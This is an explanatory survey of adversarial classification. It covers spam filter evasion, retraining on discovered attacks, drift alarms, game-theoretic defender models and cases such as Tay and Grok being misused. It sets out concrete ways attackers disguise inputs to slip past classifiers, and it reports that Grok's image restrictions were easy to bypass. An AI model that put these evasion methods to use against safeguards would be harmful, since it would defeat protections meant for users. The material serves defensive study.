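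Greylisting is a small-scale form of passive defence. The server temporarily refuses mail from each unknown sender, as if it were offline to that sender alone. Its rule for judging messages stays the same, so the filter's blind spots remain. Greylisting passes the two-question test because most legitimate senders can wait and many spammers won't. It disrupts little legitimate mail because most mail comes from senders the server already knows, though some legitimate servers wait an hour or more before retrying and a few never retry. Spammers can get round it by retrying. As Kucherawy and Crocker point out, those who then send often enough to stay on the list of known senders won't face the delay again.

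The delay also gives the defender time to gain information, since a new source of spam may be on a shared blocklist by the time it tries again. The same reasoning can justify holding all mail for an hour while engineers update a filter, though without the update all the held messages would be delivered at the end of the hour. In the worked example, an hour's hold delays 995 legitimate messages and lets the new rule catch 100 evasive ones, so it is worthwhile if an evasive message does about ten times as much harm as delaying a legitimate one. That is rarely true of an advertisement, but may well be true of a virus that wipes computers.

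Quarantine holds suspicious messages until someone has reviewed them, but the filter takes an evasive message for legitimate and so has no reason to quarantine it. A filter with a third label, "unsure", may catch messages close to the boundary, but Nelson, Barreno and colleagues warn that too much unsure mail is almost as troublesome as outright errors. Delaying mail from one suspicious sender spares everyone else but, like an account ban, fails once the spammer switches to another address.

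Instead of going offline, the provider could keep the filter sorting mail and hide its verdicts. It can easily avoid telling a sender that the filter has blocked a message. But a spammer with a test account is also the recipient, and recipients have to be able to find their mail.

Going offline is therefore useless against spam if it means shutting down a whole spam filter, or the mail service behind it, and changing nothing else. Briefly refusing mail from unknown senders does help, because it takes few resources and stops careless spammers, though it won't stop someone patiently searching for a blind spot.

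### AI services that went offline after misuse

Companies have taken AI services offline when people could do without them for a while. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (quoted in the BBC's *Tay*). Tay was a chatbot, not a classifier, but Microsoft couldDeactivate it because nobody depended on it for anything urgent. The shutdown stopped the offensive posts, but Microsoft did not expect that alone to make Tay safe. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company apologised and said that Tay would return only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious use.

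A decade later, xAI tried a narrower restriction on its chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers had counted thousands of non-consensual images an hour. On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation to paying subscribers. This took the feature offline for most users of the social network X but did not stop subscribers from making the same requests. Anyone could also still generate images in the separate Grok app, according to TechSpot (2026).

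Five days later, the company introduced measures meant to prevent Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that these applied to subscribers as well. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company also blocked all users from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal. This was closer to active defence, because it restricted the requests themselves and not just who could make them. However, TechSpot noted reports that the new restriction was easy to bypass.

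## How well does retraining on discovered attacks work?

Unlike a shutdown, retraining is meant to close the blind spot. When someone discovers an evasive instance, a person or a trusted tool confirms that it is positive. The operator adds it to the training data with that label, often along with generated variants, and retrains the classifier. The operator then checks how many legitimate inputs the new version blocks and puts it into service. The attacker looks for another blind spot, and the cycle repeats.

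Retraining works much better when this loop is fast. Suppose an attacker needs S hours to find a working evasion, the operator needs R hours to discover it and deploy a fix, and each fix sends the attacker back to the start. The attacker then has a working evasion for a fraction R/(R + S) of the time. In the earlier mail example, the attacker's search took ten hours, so evasive messages would get through 71% of the time if the operator's loop took a day and 9% if it took an hour. This assumes that every fix stops the attack completely and that each search takes as long as the last, neither of which is certain.

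### How evasions come to light

The operator can't retrain on an attack that nobody has noticed, and the classifier labels a successful evasion as legitimate. Spam is the easiest case, because it reaches someone who can report it. A fraudulent payment may go unreported until the cardholder reads a statement weeks later, and a program that quietly steals passwords may never be reported. Reviewers can check a random sample of the inputs the classifier accepted, but if one in 10,000 of those is evasive, they have to check about 10,000 to find one.

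Operators can also set up honeypots, systems that exist only to be attacked (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*). In one project, researchers ran fake profiles on Myspace and Twitter to collect spam. Since a honeypot has no real users, almost anything sent to it is suspect. However, it will miss an attacker who targets only one particular company.

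A drift alarm looks for changes in the traffic itself, without needing labels. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, built one from two models that use different features of the same input. The operator acts only on the first model's labels, so an attacker's queries reveal nothing about the second. An input that the attacker has tuned to get past the first model will often still look malicious to the hidden one, and a rise in disagreement between them suggests an attack. The alarm tracks a running average,

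Dₜ = λ · Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · dₜ, with λ = (N − 1)/N

where dₜ is 1 if the models disagree about input number t and 0 if they agree, and N sets how many recent inputs count. It goes off when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level.

Suppose N is 1,000, the models normally disagree on 2% of inputs, and the alarm goes off at 5%. If an attack pushes the disagreement rate to 40%, the average passes 5% after about 80 inputs. But if evasive inputs make up only 1% of the traffic, the average settles just under 3% even if the models disagree on every one of them, so the alarm does not go off.

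After an alarm, the operator has the next batch of inputs labelled by hand and retrains only if accuracy has clearly fallen. A false alarm wastes some labelling but doesn't change the decision rule. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this procedure on simulated streams of 100,000 inputs, each with five successive attacks. The data included phishing pages and the mouse movements of people and bots. A classifier that never retrained was right 51% to 55% of the time over the whole stream. With the alarm and retraining, accuracy was 88% to 97%, and the operator needed labels for only 5% to 7% of the inputs. Labelling every input raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

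An older alarm, which looked for inputs the classifier was unsure about, did much worse. It missed every attack on two of the four data sets because the simulated attacker avoided such inputs. However, the new alarm's task was easy in one respect, because half of all inputs during each attack were evasive, far more than most services would see.

### When retraining has nothing to work with

Relabelling some evasions and retraining on them doesn't help, because they match legitimate inputs on every feature the classifier uses. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues show that a strict classifier makes this more likely. Suppose legitimate messages come from a known sender and use ordinary wording, while spam does neither. A spammer can fool a filter that accepts either sign by faking the sender, the wording or both. If the spammer fakes only one, the operator can retrain the filter to require the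 other. If the spammer fakes both, those two features can't separate the spam from legitimate mail. A strict filter requires both signs from the start, so any spam that gets past it has faked both.

A filter that requires both signs is harder to fool, but an attacker who gets past it has already faked both. With ten yes-or-no features, a random input gets past a filter that requires all ten about once in 1,000 tries, compared with once in two tries for a filter that checks only one. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, the share of attacks that got through was 46 percentage points lower on average for classifiers with a tight boundary around the legitimate data. The attacks that did succeed were harder to tell from legitimate inputs, and so harder to detect and retrain against. The operator then has to measure something new, such as where the links in a message lead. Sethi and Kantardzic keep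 some useful features in a hidden model so that the operator still has features to retrain with.

### Retraining until no new evasions appear

One discovered evasion is a thin basis for a new decision rule, so operators often generate variants of it. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this idea into an algorithm that works with any learning method. It needs a stand-in for the attacker, called O. Given the current classifier and a positive instance, O returns the altered version that the attacker would send, or the original if no alteration is worth its cost. O can be a simulation or can draw on records of real attacks. The algorithm runs as follows:

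1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each positive instance in that data, use O to find the attacker's best alteration against the current classifier.
3. Add every alteration that is not yet in the training data, labelled positive.
4. If step 3 added anything, retrain on the enlarged data and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The algorithm is certain to stop if the number of possible alterations is finite, and in the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds. When it stops, O's best replies to the final classifier are already in the training data, but the classifier may still get some of them wrong, so evasion may still be possible. The operator can count the final classifier's errors on the enlarged training data, and this count is an upper limit on its false positives on the original data plus the evasions that O can still achieve. If the classifier makes 12 errors,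 for example, the two come to at most 12 in total.

The guarantee also depends on O. It doesn't cover a real attacker who finds a better alteration than O does, or one who starts from a positive instance unlike any in the training data. Finding the best alteration is often computationally intractable, so Li, Vorobeychik and Chen used a search that improves one feature at a time and restarts from many random points. They proved a looser guarantee for this search, which allows for the chance that it misses the best alteration.

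On emails from the company Enron, using 30 features, the algorithm did nearly as well as a method that solves directly for the best classifier. That method can't handle many more features, but the retraining algorithm also worked with 2,000. It greatly reduced the success of simulated attacks without much loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it still worked when the assumed cost function for the attacker was wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier used a similar loop, known as adversarial boosting, to harden ensembles of decision trees, but they did not analyse it in this general form.

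### Memorising attacks or learning from them

A retrained classifier might block the attacks in its training data and little else, so researchers have to test it on attacks it hasn't seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes such a test. Its classifier detects whether a computer chip is being used to train an AI model, which regulators would need to know if governments limited such training. The classifier reads nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round.

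After training on a family of disguises, the classifier caught disguises of that kind 100% of the time. When one family at a time was left out of training, it caught between 59% and 100% of the disguises in that family in the first round, and between 98% and 100% in the fourth. In the fifth round, the attacker could study the inner workings of the fourth-round classifier, and some disguises got past it 94% of the time. After retraining on the other fifth-round disguises, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of those it had not trained on, a weakness that a test on familiar attacks alone would have missed.

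Even the tests on unseen families may somewhat overstate how well the classifier performs. Rahman and Tajdari added new measurements to it after seeing how the disguises worked, so its designers already knew the families left out of training. The fifth-round disguises also targeted the previous version, and an attacker with a copy of the final version might do better. Still, training a model takes about three times as much energy as running it on the same amount of data. That difference is hard to hide, so this classifier has a lasting signal to learn, whereas spam has no comparable physical signature.

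*NetGuise* tested a classifier against an attacker who got a new attempt after every retraining. The classifier tries to identify an application from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection, and the attacker pads or delays packets to make a blocked application look like a specific permitted one. The success rate is the share of disguised connections that the classifier mistakes for that permitted application. In each round, the attacker trained a new disguising program, and the operator then retrained the classifier from scratch on the original data plus an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic, correctly labelled.

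| Times the classifier had retrained | Success of *NetGuise* disguises | Drop since the previous round | Success of the strongest rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points | 17.8% |

Each drop in the attacker's success rate is a little over half the one before. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at around 39%, though four rounds are few to extrapolate from. The classifier must have learned something beyond its training examples, because every figure comes from new disguises. But the same method produced all the disguises, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would also resist disguises made by a different method. The attacker also had the advantage of seeing all 30 packets before altering any. When it had to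 alter each packet as it came, its average success rate against a classifier that had not been retrained was only 33%.

Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, reversed the usual roles. Website visitors solve image CAPTCHAs to prove they are human, for example by picking out all the pictures of buses. In this study, the classifier belonged to a program that solves CAPTCHAs. The CAPTCHA operator slightly altered the pictures to make the classifier fail, so the solver was the side that retrained.

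Before retraining, the alterations cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to zero. A larger, slower model, which the alterations barely affected, supplied the labels for retraining, and about 70% of them were correct. After retraining on about 10,800 altered pictures, the classifier correctly labelled 65% of a separate set that the operator had altered in the same way. With perfect labels, it reached 71%. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,800 pictures. Labelling errors lowered accuracy by six points, and deliberate poisoning could lower it further.

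Because these altered pictures were aimed at the old version of the classifier, Salman and Bicakci also simulated a year in which the operator prepared new alterations every month, using a substitute for the retrained classifier. Retraining brought average accuracy on the altered pictures back to between 60% and 64%, but the next attack still did damage. When the operator could reproduce the solver's training exactly, accuracy before each retraining averaged 28%. When the solver's training examples were merely in a different order, the average was 53%. The noisy labels raised it to 58% because they made the solver harder to copy. A spam filter's operator could likewise keep some details of the retraining unpredictable.

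### Forgetting old attacks

A neural network updated using only new examples often gets worse at what it learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it gives attackers a reason to retry old evasions. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained an image classifier against five kinds of attack, one after another. The classifier then correctly labelled 58% of pictures altered by the last attack but only 46% to 50% of those altered by the earlier four.

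Wang and colleagues also tested a design that adds a separate component for each attack and chooses one for each picture. It scored between 67% and 70% on all five attacks, which suggests that they were about equally hard to resist and that forgetting, rather than an easier last attack, explains most of the gap.

Other remedies penalise changes to the parts of the network that matter most for earlier tasks, or mix stored examples of old attacks into the new training data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that all of them involve a compromise, because a network that preserves too much of its earlier training is slow to learn new attacks.

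Mixing in old examples doesn't always prevent forgetting. Salman and Bicakci taught their classifier one new category at a time, using five pictures of it and five from each old category. Accuracy on the old categories fell from 83% to 76% when the new category was taxis or tractors, and to 66% when it was boats. Taxis look much alike, but boats range from rowing boats to yachts, so the network had to change more to recognise boats. For the same reason, learning a varied family of attacks may well cause more forgetting than learning a uniform one. Using 23 pictures of taxis instead of five reduced the loss in accuracy from 6.8 points to 3.3.

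The operator can also retrain from scratch on every attack found so far. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen's algorithm keeps all the alterations it adds, and its guarantee no longer holds if the operator later removes some or gives them less weight. In the *NetGuise* experiment, the classifier started from scratch each time but trained only on the latest disguises. The first round's disguises might have started working again by the fourth, and the tests would not have shown it because they used only new ones. A simple precaution is to keep every discovered evasion as a test and deploy only versions that catch them all.

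### The cost to legitimate inputs

In the CAPTCHA study, retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to 73% with the imperfect labels and to 78% with perfect ones, so bad labels caused only part of the loss.

For a spam filter, the corresponding drawback is false positives. In the earlier example, the filter receives 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 evasive ones an hour. If each retraining raised the false-positive rate by half a percentage point, it would block five more legitimate messages an hour. If the number of evasive messages getting through fell as in the *NetGuise* experiment, the first retraining would stop about 20 more of them an hour, or four for every additional legitimate message blocked. The fourth retraining would stop only about three more, while still blocking another five legitimate messages.

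Even a low false positive rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly identified about 3% of other work as AI training. At that rate, about 300 chips would look suspicious in a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training under way. Before deploying a new version, an operator can run it alongside the old one on live traffic, without acting on its labels, and have people check any inputs the two label differently.

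Giving the classifier more information may help more than another round of retraining. When the *NetGuise* classifier could read 50 packets instead of 30, the success rate of the disguises fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as far as in four rounds of retraining. With 100 packets, it fell to 26.1%. The classifier's score on undisguised traffic, which reflects both missed and false identifications, was 98.8% with 50 packets and 97.7% with 100, compared with 97.2% with 30. However, reading more packets delays the classifier's decision, and the attacker in this test disguised only the first 30. An attacker who learned to disguise the rest might succeed more often.

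## Can blind spots be patched before anyone exploits them?

To patch a blind spot in advance, the defender has to work out what the attacker wants, how hard each change to an input is to make and how much the attacker knows about the classifier. Researchers usually model this as a mathematical game, in which each player's payoff depends on the other's choices.

### Working back from the disguise

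Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer. For each message, the operator's payoff is

U_C(label, truth) − the cost of measuring the message's features

and the spammer's payoff is

U_A(label, truth) − W(x, x′)

Here x is the message the spammer would like to send, x′ is the version the spammer actually sends, and W(x, x′) is the total cost of the changes. Each player tries to make the average payoff as high as possible. The spammer can't alter legitimate mail or the operator's training data. Measuring an email's features costs almost nothing, so the experiments left that cost out and used these payoffs:

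| Outcome | Operator's payoff | Spammer's payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
| Filter delivers spam | −1 | 20 |
| Filter delivers legitimate mail | 1 | 0 |
| Filter blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The payoffs determine how sure the operator should be before blocking a message. If a message is spam with probability p and the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, blocking earns the operator p − 10(1 − p) on average and delivering earns (1 − p) − p. Blocking has the higher average payoff only if p/(1 − p) is more than 5.5, which means the message is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not.

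The study's filter was a naive Bayes classifier, a standard spam filter at the time. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's log-odds are the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is to occur in spam than in legitimate mail. A word's absence is also evidence and has its own log-odds. The filter adds up the log-odds and, if spam and legitimate mail are equally common, blocks the message when the total exceeds ln 5.5, about 1.70.

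Suppose a filter uses only four words, with these invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent | Fall in score when a spammer adds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 80% | 10% | 2.08 | −1.50 | – |
| linguistics | 5% | 50% | −2.30 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| paper | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| talk | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | 0.47 | 1.39 |

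A message that contains only "free" scores 2.08 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.47 = 3.60, about 1.9 above the threshold. Suppose the spammer can add words but not remove any, and wants to add as few letters as possible. Adding "linguistics", which has 11 letters, would bring the score below the threshold. Neither "paper" nor "talk" is enough alone, but together they lower the score by 3.18 and have only nine letters, so the spammer's best choice is to add both.

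With thousands of words, finding the cheapest disguise is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let δⱼ be 1 if the spammer makes change j and 0 otherwise, let wⱼ be the cost of that change, and let gⱼ be the fall in score. The spammer has to

minimise Σ wⱼδⱼ subject to Σ gⱼδⱼ ≥ gap

where the gap is the distance from the original score to the threshold, and each feature can change only once. If the answer costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original. The problem is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the log-odds to whole units and building up the solution unit by unit. In their slowest case this took about half a second per email.

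The operator can run the same calculation in reverse. When a message arrives with "free", "paper" and "talk", the operator's program looks for every original that the spammer would have turned into it. Out of 10,000 spam messages in the example, 5,472 originally contain only "free", 608 contain "free" and "paper", and 1,368 contain "free" and "talk". The easiest way to disguise each of these is to add whichever of the three words are missing. Another 152 already contain all three, which brings the total to 7,600, compared with 100 out of 10,000 legitimate messages. The message is therefore 76 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, and the new filter blocks it. The plain filter counts only the 152, puts the ratio at 1.52 and lets the message through.

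The new filter also stops blocking messages that contain only "free", because a spammer would have disguised them. In the example, this and similar changes reduce false positives from 4% of legitimate mail to 1%. But they also create a new blind spot. If the spammer doesn't disguise the messages, the new filter lets through 74% of the spam that the plain filter would have blocked.

### What a correct prediction is worth

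Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters made these errors:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by plain filter | False positives of plain filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | False positives of adversary-aware filter |
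|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Using synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, about as many as the plain filter had missed before the attack. A spammer has no reason to disguise a message that already gets through, so those messages contain no disguise to undo. Substituting synonyms got fewer messages past the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter also recovered less of the loss. With a penalty of 1,000, the plain filter missed 165 undisguised messages. The adversary-aware filter missed 164 after the spammer had added words, still without a false positive.

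In these tests, the operator knew the spammer's costs, budget and method exactly. The spammer knew everything about the plain filter but didn't know that the operator had replaced it.

In a further experiment, the two sides took turns. Each round, the spammer trained a copy of the current filter on that filter's labels and used the copy to choose words to add, and the operator then adapted to the altered spam. The adversary-aware filter did better than a plain one in every round, but the operator's average payoff kept alternating between two values because the spammer repeatedly added and dropped "good" words. Once these words appeared in most spam, they no longer marked a message as legitimate, so the spammer dropped them in the next round. They then became rare in spam again, which made them worth adding in the following round.

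### Does the attacker see the classifier first?

A contest like this would settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues did not try to find one for the general case. The calculation is usually intractable, and the theory does not cover how to play against a spammer who makes mistakes.

Later researchers made the problem easier by narrowing the choice of classifiers. Brückner and Scheffer studied one-shot games, in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). They identified conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium and found algorithms to calculate it.

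Two years later, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explained when an operator can safely rely on such an equilibrium. The equilibrium must be unique, the spammer must play it too, and the spammer must know nothing about the finished filter. Anyone with a test account can break the last condition by learning how the filter behaves. They therefore used a Stackelberg game, in which the operator commits to a filter and the spammer sees it before responding. The operator anticipates that response and chooses the filter that will do best against it.

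This assumption is cautious, since email providers don't publish their filters. It is still less pessimistic than assuming the worst case, in which the spammer wants only to harm the operator, not to sell anything.

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real mail in the order it arrived, so the later spam reflected real changes by spammers. They trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later ones, in four collections. The best Stackelberg version did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in six. It did better than the one-shot version in 16 comparisons and worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference. Planning for an adversary brought little benefit on a collection that covered just three months, when spam had little time to change. On the collection where they varied the amount of training mail, the advantage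 shrank as that amount grew, and the game-based filters took much longer to train.

The mathematics behind these filters doesn't cover features that are either present or absent, which are common in spam and malware detection. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, built a Stackelberg game that covers them. They also criticise Dalvi and colleagues' model because its spammer doesn't respond to the improved filter. In their own game, each malicious message in the training data represents a separate attacker, who sees the finished filter and its scores. The model can allow for attackers who replace words with synonyms.

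The operator then has to solve a very large integer programme. Li and Vorobeychik reduced it by sorting the attackers into 100 groups and adding possible attacks to the calculation only as needed. For larger problems, retraining on simulated attacks until no new ones appear, as described earlier, gives an approximate solution.

### When a randomised classifier helps

An operator can also make a blind spot less reliable for an attacker by choosing at random between classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if an operator can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it from the labels it assigns. They also considered an operator who picks one of two classifiers at random for each input. This makes the attacker's copy less accurate, but only to the extent that the two classifiers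 disagree.

Let p be the probability that the operator uses classifier 1, and let Δ be the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. An attacker who designs an input to get past classifier 1 succeeds if the operator uses that classifier, or if the operator uses the other one and the two agree. The chance of success is

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

and for an attack designed against classifier 2 it is

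(1 − p) + p(1 − Δ)

The attacker will choose whichever is higher, so the operator does best to make them equal by setting p to one half. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. An equal split is best even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

Randomising between two classifiers may gain little, however. Two classifiers that each misclassify 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still works at least 95% of the time. In experiments on the Enron emails, randomising made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the operator used more training data and the two classifiers became more alike. Vorobeychik and Li found that against indiscriminate attacks such as bulk spam, the operator should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

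Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender choose any classifier. In their game, both sides choose at the same time, and both know all the payoffs and how ordinary users behave. The defender needs only simple rules that each block anything that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount, but must generally choose that amount at random.

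Suppose a malicious app earns its maker $100, $200 or $300 before an app store reviews it, depending on how aggressive it is, and detection costs the maker $400 in future income. For suitable false-alarm costs, the store would let the mildest version pass, catch the middle one 25% of the time and catch the most aggressive one 50% of the time. The maker would then expect $100 from each version, so none of them is a blind spot worth looking for. At equilibrium, attackers imitate only the most profitable kinds of ordinary users' behaviour.

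In this game, attackers keep their immediate reward even if the defender catches them. This assumption fits an app that does harm before its removal but, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, not a spam message that the filter blocks before anyone reads it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, let the rewards for detected and undetected attacks differ freely. Their defender may know only how likely each kind of attacker is, not which kind is attacking. Random thresholds remain optimal in their game, and the defender can learn them from labelled data.

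The models make different assumptions about who moves first and what each side knows:

| Model | Who moves first? | What does the attacker know? | What does the defender know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The defender uses a plain filter, the attacker responds, and the defender replaces the filter | The plain filter, but not its replacement | The attacker's costs and method |
| Brückner and Scheffer, one-shot | Both at once | The defender's aims, but not the filter | The attacker's aims |
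| Brückner and Scheffer, Stackelberg | The defender | The finished filter | The attacker's aims and costs |
| Li and Vorobeychik | The defender | The finished filter and its scores | How each attacker will respond |
| Vorobeychik and Li | The defender | Past labels, but not which classifier comes next | How accurate the classifiers are and how often they disagree |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | Both at once | All the payoffs, but not the threshold in use | All the payoffs, but not whether a given user is an attacker |
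| Roussillon and Loiseau | Both at once in the main version | The payoffs and their own type | The payoffs and the probability of each type of attacker |

### When the prediction is wrong

In all these models, the defender has at least a rough idea of what the attacker will do. In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when that idea is wrong. Over 40 days, they collected data on 17,091 malicious websites and about 9,500 legitimate ones a day. Their classifier was a decision tree, which sorts sites through a series of yes-or-no tests. Without an attack, it missed 0.79% of malicious sites.

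They then simulated an attacker with a copy of the classifier and two methods of altering a site's features, called A and B here. Method A changed about seven features per site and method B about six. To patch the classifier in advance, the defender altered known malicious sites in the same ways over eight rounds, training a new classifier after each round. The combined system blocked a site if either the original classifier or a majority of all nine did. Because the original could still block a site by itself, the system avoids the new blind spot in the four-word example, where undisguised spam got through.

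| Attacker's method | Malicious sites missed without patching | Missed after patching against the same method | Missed after patching against the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.6% | 3.7% | 48.2% |
| B | 89.1% | 4.4% | 59.7% |

These figures are for the defender's best training strategy, which drew on altered sites from all earlier rounds. Under the other strategies, a defender that predicted wrongly missed as many as 81% of malicious sites. The two methods mostly change different features, so training on one gives limited protection against the other. The defender also could not identify the vulnerable features with a standard ranking of how informative each one is, because most of the features the attacker favoured were not at the top.

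Patching raised the false-positive rate from 0.14% to between 0.2% and 0.9% when there was no attack. Xu and colleagues report rates of about 3% when the defender predicted the attack correctly and 4% to 7% when the prediction was wrong. This further increase is puzzling, because the attacker didn't alter the legitimate sites.

Predicting the wrong attack had even worse results in a study of PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. Its designers had proposed vaccinating the classifier by altering some malicious files in the training data to resemble the attack they expected. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, rebuilt the classifier and confirmed that vaccination worked against that attack. But accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack of their own, which made malicious files resemble harmless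 ones. Vaccinating the classifier against their own attack instead made it resistant to that attack.

The designers had also prepared for an attack that was hard to carry out. They had simulated it by changing numbers in a list of features. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to make the same changes to real PDF files, they could alter only five of the ten features directly, and altering one often changed others by accident, so the attack had little effect. Their own attacks worked on real files and reduced the typical score of 100 malicious files on the live service from almost 100% to between 28% and 42%, although Šrndić and Laskov didn't know whether the service was using vaccination.

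A wrong prediction therefore gave partial protection in the website study and essentially none in the PDF study. Li and Vorobeychik reply that relearning alone is a weak defence too. Attackers tend to evade a new classifier quickly, while the operator has to pay people to label many new examples. If the operator gets those labels from the public, attackers can submit false ones. Simulated evasions avoid most of this labelling, because a disguised copy of a known spam message is still spam and needs no new label.

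Retraining on simulated attacks can still work when the operator misjudges how much an attacker will sacrifice to change a word. Preparing for the wrong kind of attack is a more serious error. An operator can reduce that risk by patching against several kinds at once, but this takes more computing and may produce more false positives.

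## What happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other?

The attacker can respond to both retraining and advance patching. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues asked whether a classifier that periodically retrains on the attacker's queries converges to the true boundary between positive and negative inputs, and how fast. They also asked whether the attacker can mislead the classifier and evade it at the same time. Later theoretical results for particular kinds of classifier range from a handful of errors to an endless series of them.

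The contest is a repeated game. Each round has four steps:

1. The defender puts a decision rule into service.
2. The attacker, who knows the rule or has learned something about it from queries, sends an input. Legitimate users send inputs too.
3. The classifier blocks each input or lets it through.
4. The defender finds out some or all of the true labels and chooses the next rule.

If a missed attack costs a and a false positive costs b, the defender's total loss after T rounds is

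L = a · (missed attacks) + b · (false positives)

A mistake bound is a guaranteed maximum number of errors, however long the game lasts. When no available rule is perfect, theorists instead measure regret, which is the defender's total loss minus the loss from using the best single rule throughout, with attackers responding to that rule. If a filter makes 300 errors in 10,000 rounds and the best fixed rule would have made 200, the regret is 100 errors, or 0.01 per round. A good learning method brings the regret per round towards zero.

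Step 4 is hard because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, someone has to label the attacker's queries correctly. An operator who labels them all positive may prevent evasion, but some are truly negative, so the retrained classifier will also block legitimate inputs that resemble those queries.

When retraining only adds to what the classifier blocks, an attacker partway through the binary search described earlier keeps the lower bound on the cost of evasion but may have to find the upper bound again.

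### How the number of errors depends on the rule

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a whole-number score and blocks messages that score at or above a threshold. The operator knows that the correct threshold is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the thresholds that fit everything seen so far and labels each message by majority vote among them. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the thresholds on the list were wrong, and the operator deletes them. After ten errors only the correct threshold is left, so the filter makes at most ten errors, whatever the attacker sends.

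The guarantee depends on how the operator updates the filter. Suppose the true threshold is 1, and a more cautious operator starts at 1,024 and lowers the threshold only to the score of the latest evasion. An attacker who lowers the score by one point at a time will get 1,023 messages through. But this operator never blocks a legitimate message, whereas some of the halving algorithm's ten errors may be false positives.

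With a continuous score, the cautious operator may never catch up. Let scores run from 0 to 1, with the true threshold at 0.5 and the filter's at 0.8. The attacker sends messages that score 0.7, 0.65, 0.625 and so on, halving the step each time. After n evasions the filter's threshold is

0.6 + 0.2/2ⁿ

It never gets as low as 0.6, so the attacker can succeed without limit. The classifier does converge, but to the wrong boundary.

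A gap between the scores of spam and legitimate mail limits how many errors the operator makes. Suppose every spam message scores at least 0.01 more than every legitimate one. Each time spam gets through, the operator can move the threshold to 0.005 below that message's score without blocking any legitimate mail, and the attacker gets at most 60 messages through. An operator who instead puts the threshold midway between the highest score known to be legitimate and the lowest known to be spam makes at most six errors in total, counting both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail. Each error at least halves the distance between those two scores, and that distance can't fall below 0.01.

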